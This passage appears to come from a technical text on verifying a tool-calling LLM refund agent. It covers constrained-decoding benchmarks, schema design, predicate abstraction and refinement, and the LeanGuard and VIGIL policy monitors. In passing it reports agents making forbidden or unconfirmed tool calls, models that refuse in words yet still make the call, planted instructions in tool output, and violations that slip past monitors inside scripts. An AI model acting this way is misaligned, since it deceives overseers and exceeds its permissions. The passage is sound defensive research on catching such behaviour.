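Schemas can also be too complicated. Anthropic rejects a schema that takes more than 180 seconds to compile, and notes that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. The refund agent would count each rejection as malformed output and end the run after three. This would happen on every run, so a developer should notice it on the first test.

### Engines that accept too much or too little

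A provider's documentation describes how an engine is meant to behave. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested how six engines actually behaved and defined two kinds of failure. An over-constrained engine blocks some texts that the schema permits, while an under-constrained engine permits some that it forbids.

Only the second kind, where the engine accepts invalid output, threatens a safety proof. If an engine blocks a valid refund, the real agent does less than the finite model allows, so the proof still holds, although the agent may be less useful. Fixing the order of the fields, as both providers do, is harmless in this way, since JSON Schema allows any order. But if an engine lets an invalid refund through and the finite model has no class for it, the checker never examines what the scaffold does next.

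Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas from GitHub, Kubernetes configuration files, function-call definitions and other sources. They excluded the simplest and largest GitHub schemas from the experiments. Each engine had 40 seconds to compile each remaining schema and another 40 to generate one output, which a separate program validated. The open-source engines all ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas for which the output was valid.

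| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: compliance | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | under 1% | not reported |

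The commercial engines rejected most of the difficult schemas and nearly always complied with those they accepted, which suits verification. However, OpenAI accepted 13% of the medium-sized GitHub schemas and complied with only 92% of those. Outlines' low figures come mainly from timeouts, so they are weak evidence of invalid text.

A compliance rate is weak evidence about an engine, because it rests on one output per schema and a model often writes valid JSON without help. Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has 45 categories of valid and invalid examples. An engine passes a test only if it can generate every valid example and blocks every invalid one. Guidance let an invalid example through in 1 category, llama.cpp in 7, Outlines in 8 and XGrammar in 38. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories, compared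 with 25 to 42 for the others, so it seems to have accepted many schemas that it could not fully enforce. The benchmark's code is in the repository of the Guidance project, which came out ahead, but the test suite is independent of the project.

Guidance also made generation faster, taking 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the unconstrained model. Where the schema allows only one continuation, such as `"amount":` after the comma in the refund call, Guidance writes it without running the model.

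In the newest audit of XGrammar, *DConstrain* (2026), an October paper on constrained decoding for diffusion language models, examined 305 schemas. XGrammar 0.2.8 produced grammars for 298 of them in its strict mode. For 124 of these, a limited search found a complete JSON text that the engine accepted but the schema forbids. An earlier release made the same mistake on 123 of the 124. In one case, the schema required a value to match exactly one of several types, including integer and number, but the engine accepted 0, which matches both. The paper warns that this targeted search does not estimate how often the engine goes wrong overall, but it does show that a grammar can compile without errors and still be too loose.

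Some recent results are better. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), which proposes a new decoding method, reports 100% schema validity on JSON for every model tested. The refund schema uses only basic types and required fields, which engines handle far better than rarer keywords. But a 100% test score doesn't establish that every possible output is valid, which a proof requires.

### Valid calls with wrong values

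Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured separately whether outputs fit a schema and whether their values were correct. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema. The sources were 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings, all converted to text beforehand so that the models' ability to process images and audio would not affect the results.

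On the encyclopedia passages, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's answers fit the schema, but only about 49% had every field right. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of individual values right on passages, 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings. In one meeting, participants set a product's target market at ages 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", an error that a schema check would not catch.

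The scoring is strict, so these figures understate how well the models would do in some applications. "United States" scores zero where the expected answer is "American", and so does a correct list in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their reference answers for passages contained errors before the final corrections. One of the ranked models is their own.

In the runs that produced these results, the schema was only included in the prompt. In a separate test of three models on the meetings, Singh and colleagues also had the provider enforce it. The share of outputs that fit the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, a drop of about seven outputs out of 115. For a verifier, it matters more that none of the three models reached 100%. Truncation may explain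 some of the failures, because the test capped answers at 2,048 tokens. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by no more than 3.3 percentage points.

Some scores that sound like measures of correctness do not depend on the output's values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) gives a function call half its marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required fields, so a call that refunds $900 instead of $150 would get full marks.

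Researchers disagree about whether constraints themselves make answers worse. As Singh and colleagues note, Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that format restrictions weakened models' reasoning. Will Kurt replied that the drop came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran Llama 3.1 8B on three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts, placing the reasoning field before the answer field. With all four engines, the model did at least as well as it did without constraints. On grade-school arithmetic, it scored 81.6% to 83.8% with the engines and 80.1% without constraints.

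*STAGE* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model that already writes good JSON. Adding XGrammar to a model trained on the task lowered schema validity by four points and value accuracy by two. Part of the drop may come from the 53 of 851 test schemas that XGrammar could not compile, which the comparison includes.

A mask can make outputs worse because it only checks that some valid ending exists, even if the model gives that ending a low probability. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000. The mask blocks the comma, and the model, forced into an unlikely continuation, writes 890000 instead of 89000. The evidence so far suggests that masking raises or lowers scores by a few points. The refund agent's safety proof still holds because it already assumes that any amount can appear. Masking can affect how often customers get the right refund,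 which the developer can measure with the constraint on and off.

### Four designs for the amount field

The schema also determines how much work is left for the verifier. The table compares four ways to define the refund amount. The third column gives the number of classes if the verifier treats each value as its own class. The last column gives the number if the verifier groups values by how the scaffold handles them under the $100 rule.

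| Design | Permitted amounts | Separate values | Classes under the $100 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 | 5 | 2 |
| Bounded number | Whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Pattern | Strings matching `^[1-9][0-9]{0,2}$` | 999 | 2 |
| Free string | Any text | No limit except the token cap | At least 3 |

If the schema enumerates the five refund amounts, the checker can use them without grouping and compare a new call exactly with the approved one. The disadvantage is that the agent cannot refund any other amount, such as $37. Numbers are safer than strings here because they avoid capitalization errors.

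Enumeration also suits the order field. The scaffold could list only the current customer's orders in the schema for each request, and the mask would then block every other order number. But each new list is a new schema, which adds a compilation delay. The scaffold should still check that the order belongs to the customer, since this takes little compute and doesn't depend on the provider's engine.

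The bounded number needs only two classes if the provider enforces the bounds, which OpenAI does and Anthropic does not. With a plain integer, the verifier has four groups: zero or less, 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and above 1,000. The first is the dangerous one because a refund of −$900 is below $100 and so passes the approval check. The result then depends on how the payment service treats a negative refund. The classifier can test the range itself and label the two outer groups malformed.

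A pattern can replace the missing bounds, because both providers support simple regular expressions. The pattern in the table permits exactly the strings from "1" to "999". A looser one such as `^[0-9]{1,4}$` permits 11,110 strings for 10,000 numbers, because "7", "07", "007" and "0007" are different strings. If the scaffold compares a new call with the approved one as text, "0150" will not match "150", and the scaffold will hold a refund that a human has already approved, which is a nuisance but not a safety violation.

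An unconstrained string field allows "$150", "150 USD" and "the full price". The verifier needs one class for amounts up to $100, one for larger amounts and one for text that the conversion code cannot read, and its results depend on that code sorting strings correctly. "1.500" means 1.5 in some countries and 1,500 in others. If the approval check reads it as 1.5 and the payment service reads it as 1,500, a $1,500 payment can go out without approval.

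Some fields, such as the text in `send_message`, have to be free strings. The scaffold does not branch on that text, so one class is enough for now. OpenAI's *Function calling* also describes custom tools that take free-form text instead of fields. The schema for such a tool gives the verifier no information about the arguments, so the classes depend entirely on the code that reads the text.

The developer can apply the same design to the whole response. A JSON object whose `action` field must be lookup, refund, message or finish would put the first four classes of the alphabet into the schema. OpenAI does not allow alternatives at the top level of a schema, so the different arguments for each action would have to go one level down.

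### Keeping or dropping the malformed class

The finite model still needs its malformed class even with strict schemas on all three tools. In the table of 112 combinations of facts about a response, 67 rows are malformed. Of these, 40 involve a call with bad arguments or an unknown tool, which strict schemas are meant to prevent. But 24 of the 40 pair the bad call with an unusual stop reason, such as a paused turn, where the provider's guarantee may not apply. The other 27 malformed rows involve things like two valid calls in one response, an empty reply or an unfamiliar stop reason, which a schema for the tools' arguments does not prevent.

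The refund agent adds two more sources of malformed outputs. After a refusal, it tries a second model, which may not support strict schemas. It also counts failed requests as malformed. Keeping the malformed class adds one branch to the search at each model call, but deleting it would remove real runs, such as those that end after three malformed outputs.

The verifier can drop the class only after showing that no response from the exact engine in use can reach the class's branch. This is realistic for a small setup. Suppose a developer runs the model on their own hardware with a fixed version of the engine, and asks it for refund decisions as a single JSON object, with three possible orders, five possible amounts and no optional spaces. The schema then permits 15 texts. A program can list every text that the engine's automaton accepts and check that the list matches those 15. If it does,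 and both the token limit and the context window leave room for the longest text, the output cannot be malformed or truncated. An engine crash still needs its own branch. A developer who uses a hosted model has to keep the class, because they cannot inspect the engine or stop the provider from changing it.

Someone who is only looking for bugs can leave a class out to make the first search faster. Any violation the checker finds would also occur in the full model, because removing a class adds no new behavior. If the search finds no violations, the verifier has to restore the class and search again before claiming a proof.

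## Reducing tool arguments to predicates

The refund class still contains a separate call for every combination of order and amount. The refund agent's schema declares the amount as a plain integer, so the number of possible calls is unlimited. Even with a ceiling of $1,000, a shop with 10,000 orders would have ten million. The scaffold can only pay, hold or reject a valid refund call, and it decides by testing a few conditions. Predicate abstraction keeps the answers to such yes-or-no tests, called predicates, and discards the argument values.

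### Replacing values with answers

Graf and Saïdi (1997) proposed the method in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, for programs with infinitely many states. A small illustration comes from Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck (2017), in *Probabilistic Program Abstractions*. A variable x takes whole values from −2 to 2, and the only predicate is x < 0. The five values shrink to two abstract states: "yes" stands for −2 and −1, and "no" stands for 0, 1 and 2. With predicates p₁ to pₙ, a concrete state z maps to

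α(z) = (p₁(z), …, pₙ(z)),

and an abstract state a stands for every z with α(z) = a. There are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, however many concrete ones there are.

Some combinations of answers are often impossible, because one answer can determine another. The predicates x < −4 and x < 3 have four combinations of answers, but only three can occur, because any number below −4 is also below 3. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, can test each combination and discard the impossible ones.

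The finite model also needs transitions. Suppose the program adds 1 to x. For each predicate, Graf and Saïdi use a theorem prover to check whether the predicate is true after the step for every concrete state in the current combination of predicate values, and whether it is false for every one. If x was below −4, then x < 3 is true afterwards. If x was 3 or more, x < 3 stays false. For values from −4 to 2, the result depends on the exact value of x, which the finite model doesn't include, so the model has to allow both outcomes.

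The prover may also fail to prove something that is true, in which case the finite model again allows both answers. This can add runs but never removes one, so the finite model over-approximates the real system, allowing all of its behaviours and possibly more. A safety property that holds in the finite model therefore also holds in the real system.

Proofs take most of the computing time. Each combination the search reaches needs up to two proofs per predicate for every transition. In the worst case the search reaches nearly all 2ⁿ combinations, but it usually reaches far fewer. Graf and Saïdi tested the method on a Philips protocol that sends packets of messages and gives up after a fixed number of retries. Their 19 predicates have 524,288 combinations, and the protocol's processes could be in any of 24 joint positions in their code, but the search found only 475 states. It took five hours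 on a 1990s workstation. In earlier proofs of the same protocol, people had to supply the key intermediate facts by hand.

### Eleven classes for the refund agent

Graf and Saïdi's tool takes its first predicates from the property and from the program's guards, the conditions that decide which step runs. They call the guards essential because a combination of predicate values that fixes the truth value of every guard determines exactly which branch the code takes. The tool also splits compound conditions into their parts, because a single predicate for "A or B" doesn't show which of the two is true, and the method then usually loses too much information.

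After the classifier has accepted a refund call, the refund agent's scaffold does this:

```
if not owns(customer, order):        reject
elif refund_sent:                    reject
elif amount <= 100:                  pay
elif approved == (order, amount):    pay
else:                                hold
```

Holding a call stores it as pending, and a human's approval copies it into `approved`. The flag `refund_sent` has only two values, so the finite model can keep it unchanged. The classifier has already labeled zero and negative amounts as malformed.

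A verifier who looks only at the call will find two predicates, "the order belongs to this customer" and "the amount is above $100", which split the seven classes as follows.

| Class | Predicates that apply | Classes after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Own order, above $100 | 4 |
| Lookup | Own order | 2 |
| Message, final answer, refusal, truncated, malformed | None | 5 |
| Total | | 11 |

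The approval property does not need the split for lookups, because the scaffold fetches the order either way, but a privacy property such as "the model never receives another customer's order" does. None of the refund agent's rules prevents such a lookup, so the checker would refute this property with a one-step run. Applying the ownership test to lookups as well would fix this.

Small differences between the code and the property produce extra predicates. If a programmer wrote `amount < 100` where the rule says that exactly $100 needs no approval, the list would contain both "above $100" and "at least $100". Together these distinguish three cases: below $100, exactly $100 and above $100. The checker would then show that the scaffold holds a $100 refund that it should pay.

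### What the finite model forgets

The fourth line of the scaffold's code compares the new call with the approved one. Taking predicates from the guards and the property would have produced this comparison as a third predicate, but it is easy to miss because it involves two calls instead of one. Leaving it out shows what happens when a predicate is missing.

*Automatic Predicate Abstraction of C Programs* (Ball, Majumdar and colleagues, 2001) describes a tool called C2BP. It takes a C program and a list of predicates, and produces a program with the same control flow whose only variables record whether each predicate is true. For each assignment, the tool computes what must be true beforehand for a predicate to be true afterwards. For `x = x + 1` and the predicate x < 5, that condition is x < 4. If x < 4 is not on the list, the tool searches for listed predicates that imply it. If x = 2 is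 on the list, for example, the tool sets x < 5 to true after the assignment whenever x = 2 was true before it. If the listed predicates don't determine whether x < 5 will be true or false, its variable takes an arbitrary value.

Predicates are the wrong choice for a counter like the one that limits the refund agent to 8 model calls. If the verifier replaces the counter with the predicate "calls ≥ 8", it cannot always tell whether `calls = calls + 1` makes the predicate true, because that depends on whether calls was already at least 7. The finite model therefore contains a run that stays below the limit forever, and the checker reports that the agent may never stop. Adding "calls ≥ 7" only moves the problem down by one. The problem disappears when the verifier uses all eight predicates from "calls ≥ 1" to "calls ≥ 8". Only 9 of their 256 combinations are possible, one for each counter value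 from 0 to 8, so they have no advantage over the counter itself.

### A $5,000 refund that cannot happen

With eleven classes, the finite model can record that a human has approved some refund on the customer's own order above $100, but not which one. Checking the approval property produces this run:

1. The model returns a refund on the customer's own order, above $100. The scaffold holds it.
2. A human approves.
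3. The model returns a refund on the customer's own order, above $100. The scaffold's comparison comes out as equal, so it pays. The property's comparison comes out as different, so the checker reports a violation.

Both comparisons involve the same two calls, but the finite model has no predicate for either, so it assigns each an arbitrary result separately. Filling in values that fit the path gives a readable report that a human approved a $120 refund on order 17 and the scaffold paid $5,000.

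The programmer tests the report by replacing the language model with a stub that returns these two calls and running the real scaffold. The scaffold compares $5,000 with $120 and holds the second call because the amounts differ. The reported violation is a spurious counterexample, meaning that the finite model allows it but the real system cannot produce it.

Strictly, the replay shows only that this pair of amounts fails. A scaffold that mistakenly compared the last two digits would also hold the $5,000 call, but would pay $220. Calling the whole path spurious requires showing that no values work, and a solver can do this. Let (o₁, a₁) be the held call and (o₂, a₂) the later one. The path requires

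- owns(customer, o₁) and a₁ > 100, so that the scaffold holds the first call
- approved = (o₁, a₁), after the human's decision
- owns(customer, o₂), a₂ > 100 and approved = (o₂, a₂), so that the scaffold pays
- (o₂, a₂) ≠ (o₁, a₁), so that the payment breaks the property.

The last three lines contradict each other whatever the orders and amounts are. The contradiction comes entirely from comparing the two calls, not from ownership or the $100 limit, so the missing predicate is "this call matches the approved call".

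The faulty scaffold from the start of the example marked the order as approved and ignored the amount, so the third line would require only that o₂ is marked as approved. The four lines then have a solution, such as $150 approved and $900 paid on order 17, so the same path is a real bug.

### Twelve classes after refinement

Three predicates on a refund call have 2³ = 8 combinations of truth values, of which 5 are possible. The last column assumes that no refund has gone out yet.

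| Own order | Above $100 | Matches the approved call | Possible? | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pays |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Holds |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Pays |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Rejects |
| No | No | No | Yes | Rejects |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | |
| No | No | Yes | No | |

The alphabet now has 12 classes, including two lookup classes and the five classes that have no arguments to abstract. The checker no longer finds the $5,000 run because both comparisons read the same answer, and the scaffold pays more than $100 only when that answer is "yes".

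The solver can't discard the last three rows from the meaning of the predicates alone, because arithmetic doesn't rule out a human approving a $50 refund. It also needs an invariant, a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. Here the invariant is that the scaffold's `approved` variable is either empty or holds a call on the customer's own order above $100. This is true because the variable starts empty, only an approval writes to it, an approval copies the pending call, and a call becomes pending only after passing both tests. Graf and Saïdi also supply known invariants to the prover. A verifier who skips the proof has to keep all 8 combinations, which makes 15 classes. The result is still safe, but the search is larger.

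The same invariant limits which classes are available in each state. Before any approval there is nothing to match, so only the other 11 classes can occur. If the finite model allowed the matching class in those states, the checker would report a payment that no human had approved, which would also be spurious.

The procedure of the last few paragraphs is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000) automated in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*. In outline:

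1. Build a finite model from the current predicates and check the property.
2. If the property holds, stop. It holds for the real system as well.
3. If the checker finds a violation, test whether the real system can follow the same path.
4. If it can, stop and report a bug.
5. If it can't, find a predicate that rules the path out, add it, and return to step 1.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues build their initial model by analysing the program's control structures. They keep it small by giving each variable its own level of detail. The conference version of *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) mentions a test on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 one-bit latches, which has too many possible states to enumerate.

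Step 5 is the hardest to automate. *Generating Abstract Explanations of Spurious Counterexamples in C Programs* (Ball and Rajamani, 2002) calls it a central problem for C programs and proposes a solution. The useful predicate may not appear in the property being checked. Graf and Saïdi checked the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender repeats each message until the receiver acknowledges it. The property was that the list of received messages either equals the list of sent messages or lags one behind. Adding the two halves of this property as predicates gave no extra precision, but adding a predicate about the channel's contents, that the last message sent is the head of the sender's list, was enough.

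The loop may also run forever. If the refund agent had an unlimited counter, each new predicate about it could require another. Ball and colleagues say that their refinement process, part of Microsoft's SLAM toolkit, may not converge in theory but had converged on every Windows NT device driver they had analysed. The effort depends more on the number of predicates than on the length of the code. A 6,500-line floppy driver needed 23 predicates and 5,509 calls to a theorem prover, while a 350-line driver needed 30 predicates and 3,034 calls.

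The computation needed for checking can grow exponentially with the number of predicates, so it helps to choose predicates that each cover many cases. Ball, Millstein and Rajamani (2001) do this in *Polymorphic Predicate Abstraction* by using symbolic names for values, so that a few predicates replace many specific ones. Similarly, the predicate "matches the approved call" replaces "is order 17 for $120", "is order 17 for $121", and so on for every call a human might approve.

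### Unlikely runs are still real runs

Under arbitrary choice, every sequence of classes that the scaffold allows is a run of the system under test. A counterexample is therefore never spurious just because no sensible model would behave that way, though developers will often want to dismiss it for that reason.

Branching in the finite model has two sources, which are easy to confuse because they have the same notation in model checkers. Some branches come from the language model's output, and all of these are real. Others come from information lost in the abstraction, and these may have no counterpart in the real agent. Holtzen and colleagues describe the branching in ordinary program abstraction as representing this second kind of uncertainty. Every spurious counterexample depends on at least one branch of the second kind.

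The finite model can lose the information by discarding data, as in the $5,000 run, or by leaving out a detail of the scaffold. Suppose the verifier omits the flag `refund_sent` from the state. The checker then reports a run with two $50 refunds, which breaks the limit of one. In the replay, the scaffold rejects the second refund, so the counterexample is spurious. The remedy is to add the flag to the state, since no new question about the language model's output would help.

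Software that restricts the model's output counts as part of the system. If a schema lists only the customer's own orders, and the developer has shown that the engine enforces the list exactly, then a counterexample that begins with the model choosing another customer's order is spurious. The counterexample is genuine if the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, or if the only evidence against it is that the model has never made the mistake in testing. The developer can fix the plausible failures first and accept an implausible one by writing the assumption into the claim, but the proof then holds only if the model behaves as assumed.

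### Trusted records and missing answers

The finite model assumes that the agent evaluates each predicate correctly. The call alone is enough to evaluate "above $100", but "belongs to this customer" also requires the shop's records, and "matches the approved call" requires a record of what the human approved. If a tool had an argument such as `customer_verified`, the predicate's value would be whatever the language model wrote, and the checker would set it to "yes" whenever that led to a violation.

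*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its predicates with ordinary code over trusted records. The predicates, written in the programming language and proof assistant Lean 4, check every tool call before it reaches the tool. One predicate tests whether an order belongs to the authenticated customer. Before each decision, an adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts that the rules need. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed has no effect.

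A confirmation in LeanGuard can be used only once, and it applies to one action with its exact arguments, the details the customer saw, and the version of the database on which the permission depends. This is stricter than the refund agent's approval, which would remain valid if the order changed while the human was deciding. LeanGuard also records a call before running it and counts a single-use action as used from then on. In the refund agent, this would mean setting `refund_sent` before contacting the payment service. Otherwise, if a payment succeeded but the request timed out, the agent could send the payment again.

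LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. Permits say which calls are allowed at all, requirements add conditions, and forbids exclude calls outright. It allows a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no predicate failed to evaluate).

The last condition covers cases like the refund with no amount, which passed the approval check when the code read the missing amount as zero. LeanGuard treats the missing value as an error and denies the call. The refund agent's classifier labels such a call malformed, so every refund left in the finite model has a definite answer to each question.

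The runtime executes the same definitions that the proofs cover, which removes one common gap between a model and its code. Sankar and colleagues prove that the evaluator agrees with a separate temporal-logic definition of the policy on every history. The guarantee holds only if the rules are right, the adapter reports the database accurately, and every consequential call passes through the check.

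They tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops, airlines and telecom companies, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Their policies have 45 rules for 43 tools. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it they carried out none, which is guaranteed because LeanGuard runs only the calls it allows. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of conversations, which is a more informative result. Of these, 338 were changes without the customer's confirmation and 268 concerned something the customer did not own. Commercial agents typically use larger models, but classes of calls that a developer might dismiss as absurd did occur in these tests.

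Enforcement modestly reduced task completion. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard, 68.9% when a denial came without explanation, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% is not statistically significant. In the shop conversations, which are the closest to the refund agent, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with explanations. Adapter errors in handling price precision, rather than agent mistakes, caused 72 of the stopped calls.

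The experiment also used a separate language model call in place of a confirmation screen. The model judged from the conversation whether the customer had agreed, and it was sometimes wrong. The proofs do not cover that step. A real confirmation button would avoid the problem, as would the refund agent's human approver, provided the scaffold records the decision directly.

Since the predicates are executable, LeanGuard can also search for a nearby call that the rules allow. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 denials caused by argument values, and the search found a provably acceptable change for 88 of them, in a median of 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task success is unknown.

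### A vocabulary taken from the run

LeanGuard uses a set of predicates reviewed for each domain before any agent ran. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its vocabulary from the run itself, so that it can enforce the written instructions of many third-party skills without separate code for each one. Its monitor turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a bounded record of the output. The actions, argument names and values that have appeared so far form a finite vocabulary. A language model translates the skill's instructions into rules that may use only this vocabulary, and the Z3 solver tests each rule against the recorded events.

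The rules have a fixed set of forms, such as "this never happens" and "this happens only after that". Their conditions can test whether an argument's value is in a set or fits a text pattern, and can require two events to share a value. The language has no "greater than", but in a finite run a set can replace it. If the run so far contains refunds of $50, $150 and $900, "above $100" becomes the set {150, 900}.

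Assigning symbols to arguments as they appear is enough to judge one run, but not to prove a property of all runs, because a $901 refund has no symbol until the agent requests it. The refund agent's 12 classes cover every amount in advance.

The approval property would also need care in VIGIL. As Li, Chen and colleagues describe the form, a rule links two events through one shared value. A rule that links them only by order number would accept a $900 refund after an approval for $150. Adding a second rule that links them only by amount would still allow a $900 refund on order 17 if a human had approved $150 on order 17 and $900 on order 18. The scaffold could avoid this by logging each approved call as a single value that combines the tool, order and amount.

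Unlike LeanGuard, VIGIL treats a condition on a missing argument as false. A refund with no amount therefore fails the condition that the amount is in {150, 900}, so a rule about large refunds does not apply to it. The policy needs a separate rule against such calls.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs that they had labelled, 72 with a violation and 80 without. It found 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms. Two earlier systems judge one call at a time; AgentSpec found 34 of the violations and Progent found 40. A language model that read the whole run found 48. On AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL did about as well as the language model.

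Without the step that extracts argument values from commands and scripts, VIGIL found 63.9% of violations instead of 95.8%, and its precision fell from 89.6% to 78.0%. Many rules about agents depend on which file, mode or target a call names, so an alphabet of tool names alone could not express them. A check took about 4.4 seconds on average, nearly all of it for the language model that writes the rules, while the solver needed 0.27 seconds.

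The remaining errors came from turning actions into events and from turning instructions into rules. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so neither became an event. One false alarm came from an instruction about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk" when it wrote the rule, so the monitor flagged a change to a single appointment.

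Such translation errors seem to be common. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. For LeanGuard, a model also drafted the rules, but the researchers corrected them by hand before the experiment. The refund agent's list of predicates is short enough to write without a model, and the programmer can test each predicate at its boundary, with refunds of $100 and $101, an order from another account, and an approved call with one digit changed.

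## Free text whose meaning matters

One of the twelve classes contains every valid `send_message` call, regardless of the message's content. This works unless the scaffold's branching or the property being checked depends on what the text means. For example, the scaffold might bring in a human when the model declines to help, or the property might be "the agent never tells a customer that a refund has gone out when it hasn't". Both cases require a rule that sorts texts by meaning, and ordinary code can't do this reliably because the model can phrase the same thing in many ways.

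Text that only another model reads needs no such rule. Suppose the refund agent passes a summary of the conversation to a second model. Under arbitrary choice, the checker lets the second model return any class after any prompt, so it already explores every run that the summary's wording could cause.

### How often model text reaches other services

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting applications and language models in a graph. In 26.52% of them, the model's output goes straight to an external service such as email, a messaging app or a database. In another 41.80%, it passes through some workflow logic first. Only 2.78% have a human approval step on such a path.

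"Workflow logic" is a broad category, because even a step that only parses the output counts. In one invoice template, code repairs the model's JSON, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database, but none of these steps fully checks the extracted amounts against the original invoice. The figures measure how people design public templates, many of which may be tutorials, not how often running systems send unchecked text.

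### Refusals in prose

If the refund agent's model writes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that refund", the classifier labels the response as a final answer, and the scaffold sends it to the customer. No money moves, because the response contains no call. The refusing words themselves are not evidence that the agent took no action.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in words but still make the forbidden tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat with tool use over 2,304 prompts and five models. In the worst case, the gap between the two was 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training models to refuse in text reduced harmful calls by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models, but two others stopped calling tools even for harmless requests. These were single training runs, so the effect sizes are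 uncertain. The paper concludes that a written refusal does not certify that the model withheld the call.

This mistake can't affect the refund agent, because a valid call determines the class regardless of the surrounding text. But a scaffold that brings in a human when the model refuses in prose has to recognise the refusal.

### A verdict next to the text

One solution is to require an enumerated verdict alongside the text. For example, a response could have a `status` field with the values "done", "declined" and "needs a human". The scaffold would branch on this field and ignore the prose. This uses a few more tokens and adds a class for each value. The resulting proof covers only the field, because the finite model contains no information about the text. A language model could still write "done" next to a paragraph apologizing for not finishing the task.

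Verdicts work better for human approvals. Suppose the scaffold holds a $150 refund, and the reviewer replies by email, "Fine, but only $100 of it, and check that she sent the shoes back." That reply neither approves nor rejects the $150 refund. One n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe avoids the problem by asking for a decision through Slack or email and giving the workflow separate branches for approved, rejected and timed out. The refund agent can do the same and add any comment to the transcript without branching on it.

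### A second model as the classifier

The scaffold can also use a second model to classify the text. For example, the second model could label each outgoing message "promises a refund" or "no promise", and the scaffold could hold every message labeled "promises a refund" until the refund has gone out.

The cautious way to model this is to let the classifier return either label for any text. The checker can then prove that no message *labelled* as a promise goes out early, however bad the classifier is. It cannot prove this for every message *containing* a promise, because in some runs the classifier gives a promise the wrong label. The classifier adds a model call per message and more branches, including some for when it refuses or returns unreadable output. The scaffold should treat those cases as promises.

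The alternative is to assume that the label is always right. The stronger property then holds, but only under that assumption, so the verifier needs to know how often the classifier errs. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the main task of a workflow, using 200 that they had labelled by hand:

| Method | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 81 | 40.5% |
| Pretrained classifier without task-specific training | 29 | 14.5% |
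| Large language model | 192 | 96% |

The keyword rules failed partly because words such as "extract" occur in every kind of workflow. A rule that looks for "refund" in customer messages would have the same problem. Most of the language model's eight errors occurred where two categories overlapped.

Spotting promises is a different task, so these rates don't carry over, but even a 4% error rate would be high. If errors were independent, a run with eight messages would have a 1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 28% chance of at least one wrong label. If a customer is looking for wording that fools the classifier, errors won't be independent, and a rate measured on ordinary messages won't apply.

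A version of this problem arose before agents with tools were common. In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 for the steps of a task such as crossing a road. Their program turned each verb phrase into a condition or action of a finite automaton, which they checked with the NuSMV model checker. The alphabet therefore consisted of the phrases GPT-3 wrote, with differences of tense and number removed. "Cross the road" and "walk across the road" remained separate symbols, so verification could fail on a correct plan. They addressed this by asking GPT-3 whether each pair of phrases had the same effect and merging those that did, which takes 190 questions for twenty phrases.

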